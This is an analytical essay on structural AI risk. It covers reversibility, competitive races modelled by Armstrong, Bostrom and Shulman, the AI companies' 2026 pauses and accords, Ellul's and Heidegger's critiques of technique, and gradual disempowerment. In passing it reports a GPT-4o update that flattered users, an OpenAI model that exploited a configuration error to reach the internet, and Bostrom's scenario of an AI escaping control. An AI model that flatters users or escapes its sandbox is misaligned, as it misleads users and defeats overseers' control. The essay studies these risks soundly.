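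AI models can be replaced quickly, which makes some mistakes much easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days, after users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company could withdraw the update for all its users at once, which no asbestos manufacturer could do with its product. Regulators have also forced changes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike custom agents as new rules loom* reported that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing that feature before rules on humanlike AI took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their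 training and testing that year.

A single model has a low control cost, by Collingridge's measure, as long as its developer runs it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall the model, because anyone may have kept a copy. But even a model that its developer still runs can be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users had grown so attached to it that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

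Replacing one model with another also leaves people just as dependent on AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites US Census data showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Adoption was growing fast, but most American firms were not using AI, and those that were may still be able to stop easily, so adoption figures alone can't establish entrenchment.

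The stronger evidence concerns companies and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Much of it was for data centres, which have all four of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. Data centres could also produce a hedging circle if companies build them to meet forecast demand and then promote AI heavily to fill them. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Owners could also use many of the buildings for other kinds of computing.

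Businesses that build products on another company's model also depend on that company. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would end access to its models for Cursor, a popular program for writing code, after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed ending access in November. Cursor could offer its customers models from other developers, which limited the damage. Having other suppliers is what Collingridge meant by keeping options open, but it would not help if every developer's models turned out to share a harmful trait.

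Regulators can still act before AI becomes as hard to remove as asbestos, but some have chosen to wait. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay gives regulators 16 more months to learn about the harms, but employers may build AI further into their hiring during that time.

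## Competition that rewards dangerous technology

A society may keep a technology it would rather be without because removing it has become too expensive, or because its rivals have it. A king who hated gunpowder, for example, still had to consider whether his neighbours would use it against him.

### Free choices with a predictable result

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits him with starting the modern debate over technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Critics reply that people invent machines, pay for them and sometimes refuse them. Some determinists, such as Jacques Ellul, answer that efficient methods spread simply because they are efficient.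 In 2015 Allan Dafoe, who later helped devise the structural perspective on AI risk, proposed that military and economic rivalry makes them spread, a theory he called "military-economic adaptationism".

Groups choose their technology for any reason, including religion, taste and habit. Some choices make a group richer or better at war. Groups that chose otherwise lose territory or trade to the stronger groups, or copy them to avoid those losses. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the stronger technology, and a historian looking back could easily think that the technology had driven events.

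Suppose that 50 kingdoms reject a new weapon, and that in each generation one in five of the remaining holdouts is conquered or gives in. Each holdout has an 80 per cent chance of lasting a generation, but only about five of the 50 last ten generations (50 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 5.4).

The example also shows why Dafoe emphasizes the scale of analysis. Dafoe thinks two people can study the same history at different scales, reach different conclusions and both be right. Someone who studies one court for 20 years will find politics, personalities and real choice, while someone who studies a continent over three centuries will find that nearly everyone ended up with the weapon.

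The mechanism also requires that the rivals can reach one another, that the technology gives a real advantage, and that no authority above them enforces limits. Japan's civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, and its new rulers restricted contact with Europeans. Gunmaking then declined for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan began to build a modern army and navy. Historians disagree about how far Japan had given up guns, but a peaceful country far from its rivals could safely neglect them.

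According to a passage reproduced by The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, no new weapon, except possibly strategic nuclear weapons, has shifted the balance of power until an army built new tactics around it. If so, competition favours a whole system of hardware, training and organisation, and a country that copies only the hardware may gain little.

### A race between two teams

Competition can also change how carefully people build a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI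 works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what the model calls enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

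Take two teams with enmity 1, in a world where the maximum capability is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. The paper's formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | A's safety | Chance of disaster in this race | Average over all pairs of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 70% | 42% |

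In the first row, both teams take full precautions and each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but would also add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it will probably not win, so it has little to lose by taking risks. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.75, team B chooses 0.6, and A wins.

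In the last row, B knows exactly how far behind it is. If A keeps its safety at 0.75, it scores 0.75. B can then lower its own safety to 0.44, score 0.76 and win with a 44 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. So A has to lower its safety too, and then B lowers its own again. The cuts stop when A's safety reaches 0.3, because B could then match A's score only by giving up all its precautions. This level equals A's lead divided by the enmity, or 0.3/1.

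Knowing a rival's position can raise the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can turn certain defeat into victory with a small cut in safety, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the odds of a team that doesn't know where it stands. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that where enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill, it can be safer for each team to know both teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

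The zero in the first row depends on there being only two teams. If a third team joins and still nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent, and with five teams it is 60 per cent. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers A's risk from 70 to 40 per cent when both capabilities are known, and from 25 per cent to zero when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims.

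No one has measured enmity or the value of skipping precautions in a real AI race, so the model can suggest the direction of a change's effect but not its size. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that teams need some safety for their product to work in the real world at all. That need would limit how far teams cut precautions, at least for the kinds of failure that customers notice.

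More fundamentally, the model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slower, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and never fail. Because the model assumes that disaster comes from rivalry, it can't be evidence that a lone developer would be safe.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row roughly described AI development, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. AI companies now publish test scores with each release, so their situation looks more like the last row.

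### Schmachtenberger's two generators

Daniel Schmachtenberger builds a much larger theory on rivalry. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a statement on his website Civilization Emerging, traces all human-caused catastrophic and existential risks to two "generator functions", underlying processes that keep producing new dangers. The first is win-lose rivalry multiplied by exponentially growing technological power. The second is the way complicated systems that people build, such as cities and supply chains, use up the complex natural systems they depend on. Forests and fisheries can repair themselves, unlike a power grid. Built systems take resources faster than nature replaces them and leave waste that nothing absorbs, until both become fragile.

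Schmachtenberger explains the first generator with lions and gazelles in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. Lions evolve slowly and gazelles evolve with them, so neither gets far ahead. The strongest lion is also only perhaps twice as powerful as an ordinary one. Technology removes both limits, because people can invent a weapon or a fishing net far faster than prey can adapt, and a president can command far more destructive force than a citizen. When one side gains a new power, its rivals copy and improve it, so their combined power keeps growing. He concludes that a civilisation that keeps playing win-lose games with such power will eventually destroy itself.

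Rutt proposed a milder remedy: governments could charge for external costs and stop money from buying political influence, without replacing the whole economic system. Schmachtenberger called this formally impossible. He argued that someone will act on a strong incentive to cause harm, and that the resulting wealth will corrupt the law meant to restrain it.

The history of leaded petrol is evidence against calling this "impossible". Ethyl had the incentive, the money and, for decades, most of the research, but it still lost in court in 1976. Schmachtenberger could reply that this took half a century, and that nobody will have that long to correct a mistake with a weapon that can end civilisation. That is a good reason to act sooner, but he would be conceding that ordinary regulation can overcome a strong incentive.

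The thesis explains some harms that occur without rivalry, but not all of them. A single company with no competitors would still have sold chlorofluorocarbons, because for decades nobody knew that they were dangerous. The second generator explains this case as waste building up in a natural system, but it doesn't explain an accident with a virus. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed a photographer who worked in the building. A worse virus could escape from a public laboratory that had no competitors and wasn't using anything up.

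Schmachtenberger defines rivalry broadly, though, as any group's attempt to get ahead in ways that may harm outsiders or a shared resource. This includes ordinary pollution as well as arms races, so a factory that poisons a river counts as playing a win-lose game even if it has no competitors. The thesis therefore covers more cases but loses most of its power to predict.

Rivals also often compete without causing a catastrophe. Airlines have competed over fares and routes for decades while flying became much safer. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official interviewed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), suggested that AI companies should define success the way airlines do, as arriving on time without a crash. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for over 40 years without a nuclear war, though luck may explain some of that.

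Schmachtenberger's claim concerns the long run, so a few decades without disaster can't refute it. But the claim depends on how risk changes over time. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 14 per cent, even if rivalry continues throughout. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether safeguards can improve faster than destructive power grows. Schmachtenberger thinks they can't unless rivalry ends, but the example of the lions and gazelles doesn't establish that.

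His website, Civilization Emerging, is more cautious in *Critical Factors*, which says that "[Almost] all" catastrophic risks share the same generators. *Critical Factors* also adds perverse incentives, broken feedback loops and short-term decisions to the list, so it comes close to claiming only that a handful of mechanisms recur, which is much easier to defend.

### Rivals that held back

Competition does not always reward the most dangerous technology. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers had told him that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that developing them might give poorer countries a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into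 force in 1975.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and defectors later reported that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

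The violation is usually, and rightly, cited as a lesson about treaties without inspection. It is also evidence about Dafoe's mechanism. The Soviet Union built the banned weapon and its main rival did not, yet the weapon brought no military or economic advantage that anyone has identified, and the Soviet Union later collapsed for other reasons. Rivalry led it to take a terrible risk but did not force the United States to follow. The United States gave up little by abstaining because it already had a deterrent, so the case is weak evidence about weapons that would have won a war.

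AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people had good reason to want but largely did not pursue. Its co-founder Katja Grace mentions human cloning, climate engineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills several hundred thousand people a year. After some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, American rules prevented human trials of strep vaccines from the late 1970s until the 2000s, a delay that may have led to many deaths.

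These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can profit from. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts specifically looked for successes. The competitive pressure also varied a great deal between cases. The first company to sell a strep vaccine would have made money, but no country's security depended on having one.

Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, uses premodern history to argue that more technological paths are viable than people assume. He points out that Cahokia, a large and powerful society in North America, managed without writing, and that Polynesian navigators developed their own methods for crossing oceans. He also warns that explanations based on competition suffer from survivorship bias, because the surviving record is a poor sample of what once worked. In the second century, for example, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what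 is now Peshawar that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. Simpler societies also sometimes beat more elaborate ones, as when the Sea Peoples attacked the states of the Bronze Age Mediterranean.

A determinist can answer that none of these societies faced a global market. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that makes technology's path more predictable. Maas replies that premodern societies were hardly static, and that a slower pace can make the effect of one invention easier to isolate. He is right that historians shouldn't dismiss these cases, but they are better evidence of what people can tolerate than of how hard it is to show restraint when a well-funded competitor is three months behind.

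### The AI companies in 2026

That is roughly the position of the leading AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It had previously committed to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

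This resembles the last row of the race model, in which a team's safety depends on its lead. It is also the clearest sign in 2026 that competition constrains companies, because a company that presents itself as unusually careful put the condition in writing. But rivalry can also be a convenient excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change it explains.

Despite competition, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company tightened security, barred internet access and restarted on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which is too short to show whether OpenAI would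 have let a rival overtake it.

Anthropic's delay is a harder test of the competition explanation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in six weeks.

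The pause delayed Anthropic less than that suggests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this on 5 November. If that pace held for a year, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far as in the year before, even with six weeks of no progress.

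Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced, less than two weeks after the company had sold shares to the public. One day's rise is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay, and the Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described the rise as a rebound from a fall the week before.

Meanwhile, the companies had been asking for a way to slow down together. In July, senior employees at several of them signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for industry-wide coordination in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

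In game theory terms, the companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would do best by racing even if it knew that the others would stop. In an assurance game, each would prefer to stop if it could be sure that the others would too. The companies' statements suggest an assurance game, which is the more hopeful case because reliable inspection could solve it. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same statements, since it gains if its rivals believe them and slow down. The companies' behavior once they can check on each other would show which game they are in. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company would let them check.

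An agreement also has to be legal. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, because customers would get less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks or at least enable them. The law therefore partly protects this competition, and legislators could make an exception for safety.

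The government chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord fits on one page.

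On 3 December officials and companies set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast anyone trains a model. Rivals will accept a shared duty that burdens them about equally and doesn't change who is ahead, so the accord is a poor test of whether they would agree to slow down.

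In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments and audits, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A legal waiting period would apply to every American company at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after the first essay.

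David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules they can afford and smaller ones can't. If he is right, a request for regulation is a way to compete rather than an attempt to escape the competition. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, which weigh more on a small developer. But his account doesn't explain why a company would delay its own next model and leave its rivals free to carry on.

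Such a law would not bind foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a complete halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. In the race model, a larger lead makes the leader safer only if enmity doesn't grow faster than the lead. For example, if export controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when both sides know their positions.

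## Methods that take over from purposes

Some philosophers and sociologists think the danger comes from technical thinking itself, the habit of looking for the most efficient way to do everything without asking whether it is worth doing. They would expect little to change if every AI company and government stopped competing, whereas Dafoe's theory would predict less pressure to adopt efficient technology.

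### Ellul's account of technique

Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, made this case at length in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about "technique", his term for all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that are as efficient as the knowledge of their time allows. Machines are only one kind of technique; others include filing systems, athletes' training plans and advertising campaigns.

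People have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to make a spark. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) explains that Ellul thought the older ones left people free because they covered only a few areas of life, people made little effort to improve them, and they seldom spread far. Each community could therefore fit its methods to the life it wanted. Ellul thought this changed around 1800, when five conditions happened to coincide: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society willing to give up old customs, and a clear intention to apply technical methods everywhere.

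He gave modern technique six main characteristics:

| Characteristic | What Ellul meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatism | Once people have calculated which method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide | Software finds the shortest delivery route and the driver takes it |
| Self-augmentation | Technical solutions create problems that people solve with more technique | Cars cause congestion and pollution, so cities hire traffic engineers and makers fit exhaust filters |
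| Monism | Techniques form a whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and refuse the bad | Nuclear power could come only after the atomic bomb |
| Linking of techniques | One technique makes others necessary | Factories drew workers into cities, which then needed urban planning and mass entertainment |
| Universalism | Technique spreads to every country and every part of life | Ports around the world use much the same ships, cranes and railways |
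| Autonomy | Technical standards override political, economic and moral ones | Industry and armies adopted automation because it had become possible |

The last characteristic, autonomy, matters most because it puts technique beyond human control. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, Ellul thought the economic, political and moral reasons for automation came after it was technically possible. But he offers little separate proof of autonomy. Heystee says Ellul treats it as the combined result of the other five characteristics, so his case for autonomy depends on his case for those five.

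Ellul's example of the bomb is weak, because the physics did not require people to build the weapon before the reactor. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb. It was part of the bomb project, so Ellul was right that the two had a common history, but Japan and Canada have since run nuclear power stations for decades without building nuclear weapons.

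### Heidegger's enframing

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published his essay "The Question Concerning Technology" in the same year as Ellul's book. He argued that technology is fundamentally a way in which things appear to people. In the modern way, which he called "enframing", everything appears as "standing-reserve", a stock of material to be used. *Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025) describes this as everything appearing "calculable, controllable, and available".

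Heidegger's best-known example is the Rhine. To people who have built a power station on it, the river is a supply of water pressure. The holiday industry now sells even the view that tourists come to admire. Heidegger feared that people would eventually see themselves as stock too, an attitude that the phrase "human resources" captures.

Ellul's technique consists of methods that people use, while Heidegger's enframing is a way of seeing the world that comes before any method. The owners of the power station on the Rhine could demolish it and still see the river as wasted energy. Ellul also thought modern technique arose from a coincidence, whereas Heidegger thought enframing was the outcome of a destiny unfolding in Western thought since the Greeks.

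This makes Heidegger's idea even harder to test as a cause of harm. Someone may see a forest only as timber, but whether they cut it down also depends on the price of wood, the law and who owns the land. Enframing might explain why cutting down the forest seems normal, but not why people cut down one forest and protect another.

### Ends that people adjust to their means

Langdon Winner made the worry more concrete in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they already have. In the passage that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, he says that questions of "how" come to overpower questions of "why".

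Winner described five ways in which this happens in large technical organisations. They control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for new missions, create the needs they serve, or publicise a crisis that justifies their expansion. American power companies did the last two at once in the 1970s, when they spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public about an energy crisis. This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, except that the companies were creating the demand on purpose.

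Winner uses NASA as an example of an organisation in search of a mission. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA grew to meet it, so at that stage the end determined the means. After astronauts landed in July 1969, NASA had a huge staff, a network of contractors and no comparable goal. If NASA were simply a tool, the government would then have decided what else it wanted and kept only the parts of NASA that could provide it.

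Instead, NASA proposed a space shuttle, new kinds of aircraft, missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies on asteroids. Winner says the basic argument was always that nobody should break up the team. Cities such as Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston had their own reasons to agree, because they depended on aerospace firms. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972. NASA had justified it partly by predicting dozens of flights a year, but the fleet flew only 135 times in 30 years. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster described relentless pressure on NASA to fly more often, so in this case finding a new purpose for an existing organisation helped to create a hazard.

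Winner suggested that society will support whatever new purpose an organisation needs to survive, if it considers the organisation important enough. NASA's history only partly supports this. The government cancelled the last three planned Moon landings and, after inflation, cut NASA's budget by more than half between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Winner says these patterns are not universal.

Hospitals may face a similar choice with AI scribes, which record and summarise doctors' conversations with patients. Brosnahan points out that doctors could give the time they save to their patients, or their employers could use it to fit in more appointments. If a hospital bought the software so that doctors could listen better, and later judged it by the number of patients seen, it would have changed its purpose to suit the tool.

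### Objections to technique as a cause

Critics have long complained that Ellul's idea is too broad to test. The New Atlantis quotes a sociologist who thought the thesis was largely true by definition, and parts of it are. Ellul says that someone who makes a real choice between methods is not doing technical work, and that a careless driver is not using technique. So no example of a person choosing an inefficient method could count against automatism. Ellul also finds technique in jazz, professional sport and Montessori schools. If technique is everywhere, researchers cannot check whether harm is lower where it is weaker.

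Efficiency also depends on a purpose. A hospital can be efficient at treating many patients in a day or at adding years to their lives, and the best method for one may be poor for the other. People have to choose a purpose before they can work out the most efficient method. Ellul could reply that they usually make this choice without noticing, by adopting whatever purpose their existing methods already serve. That is plausible, but it is Winner's claim, and it needs evidence in each case.

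Ellul also writes about technique as if it were an agent, as when he says it "tolerates no judgment from without". Heystee says Ellul did not mean this literally. Heystee tries instead to describe people performing technical operations, but admits to not always managing this, especially when discussing autonomy. The wording affects the argument, because a sentence that names the people usually has to give their reasons too. *Technique and Control*, a book about Ellul's work, notes that he plays down the motives of companies and governments. One of the first electronic computers, for example, came from the American military's need to calculate the paths of artillery shells, and war explains that invention at least as well as any logic internal to technique.

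In a 1984 paper, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker offered a rival account of how designs develop. They called it the "social construction" of technology, the idea that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Their main example was the bicycle. The standard bicycle of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel, which carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals. Athletic young men liked its speed and danger, but many women and older men saw it as a machine that could throw them over the handlebars. Makers tried tricycles and smaller wheels to attract these more cautious riders.

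When air-filled tyres arrived in 1888, their makers sold them as a solution to vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind being shaken, laughed at the tyres until riders using them began to win races. By the late 1890s nearly all makers had settled on a low bicycle with wheels of similar size and a chain driving the back one. There was no one best bicycle while people disagreed about what a bicycle was for, which is hard to reconcile with automatism. But the racers changed their minds because the new tyres were faster, so efficiency helped settle the design once people shared a goal.

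The philosopher Andrew Feenberg concluded that if designs reflect the groups that had a say in them, people can redesign technology by giving other groups a say. One of his examples is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone authority gave away in the 1980s so that people could look up phone numbers and other information. Users turned it into a popular messaging service, which its planners had not intended. This was an easy case because the telephone authority earned money from the messages, and redesign is harder when the owner stands to lose from it.

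Nolen Gertz, writing in Commonweal in 2023, defends Ellul against Feenberg's criticism that he neglected human decisions. Gertz argues that Ellul was pessimistic because he knew that human decisions drive technology, and that he wanted people to make different ones. Ellul's foreword supports this reading, since it presents his forecast as probable but says people could still prove it wrong. In later essays, Ellul called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they can. This defence works, but it makes technology's autonomy a human habit and leaves unexplained why people keep to that habit.

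### Two meanings of "out of control"

Heystee applies Ellul's ideas to the fear that a future AI system will escape human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, warn that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal and outwit anyone who tried to stop it. Without dismissing this warning, Heystee objects that it implies people are in control now. He argues that society is already out of control because it pursues efficiency in place of human ends.

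He defines something as "out-of-control" if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them. The AI that Bostrom fears meets both conditions. In Bostrom's example, an AI turns the planet into a paperclip factory, which is against nearly everyone's interests, and people cannot stop it.

The technological society does not clearly meet the first condition. Heystee argues that it is not subordinate to human purposes, but something can be independent of those purposes without acting against them, as the tides are. He also says that most people cooperate willingly, because schools and other institutions have taught them to want what technique provides, and he avoids the word "rogue" for this reason. This may be a serious loss of freedom, but it is different from a machine frustrating what people want.

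The two cases differ more sharply on the second condition. An agreement by nearly everyone to stop could come too late to stop Bostrom's AI, but it would be enough to end the pursuit of efficiency, because Heystee himself says that technique exists only in what people and their machines do. He also reports Ellul's view that enough individuals who took a stand could change the direction of society. The obstacle is reaching the agreement, which rivalry, profit and habit can all prevent without anyone losing control of a machine.

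So "out of control" changes its meaning between the two halves of the argument. Winner put the question better when he asked "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. He meant to ask whether some conditions determine how a society operates regardless of who holds power, which is close to asking about structural causes. Heystee's argument still exposes a gap in many proposals for safe AI, which include advice to proceed carefully but no explanation of what would make developers follow it.

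### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a related danger but start from nearly the opposite view of the present. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, and that two things keep them doing so. People deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, and the institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

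In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because they earn wages and because others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually take over the new tasks as well.

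Suppose a government gets 90 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending, and a general strike halves both. The government loses 45 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later provide 90 per cent of the revenue and people only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government only 5 per cent. The strikers have then lost most of their power, even though everyone still has the right to vote and strike.

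Governments also depend on people to carry out orders. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated police and soldiers might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

They expect each institution's failure to make the others harder to repair. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer depended on them, so solving the economic problem would make the political one worse. Culture might not provide a check either. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideologies whatever happened to their followers.

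In the milder outcome, people would stay rich but have little influence. In the worse one, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems could put those resources to more profitable use. Either outcome could happen through managers and officials each making a reasonable decision to hand over one more task, even if no AI system disobeyed or sought power.

The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens, and it is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as an example of governments that become more independent of the people they rule. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable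 democracy when it found oil and has remained one. A government's dependence on its citizens may therefore matter most while the country's political institutions are still weak.

Pensioners are another difficult case for the theory. Most of them supply no labour, yet in many democracies they are among the groups that politicians are most afraid to offend, because they vote. This suggests that formal rights give people some power even when they supply no labour. But pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to grow old, and nobody knows what would happen to voting rights if hardly anyone's work were needed, because no society has yet been in that position.

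Unlike Ellul's theory, this one suggests things to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that goes to labour and to AI, and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. These figures would need careful interpretation because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes, depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people. The existential danger, it argues, arises when they permanently lose the means to change the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly finds nothing inherently wrong with deferring to one. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers gives up little control if its managers can still overrule the choice and know enough to do so.

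### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passive. The feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, whereas people who lost work or status to new machines have often fought back. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects some people to become loyal to AI because their jobs or relationships depend on it, and others to organise against it. He also expects the results to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so a single worldwide decline is not inevitable.

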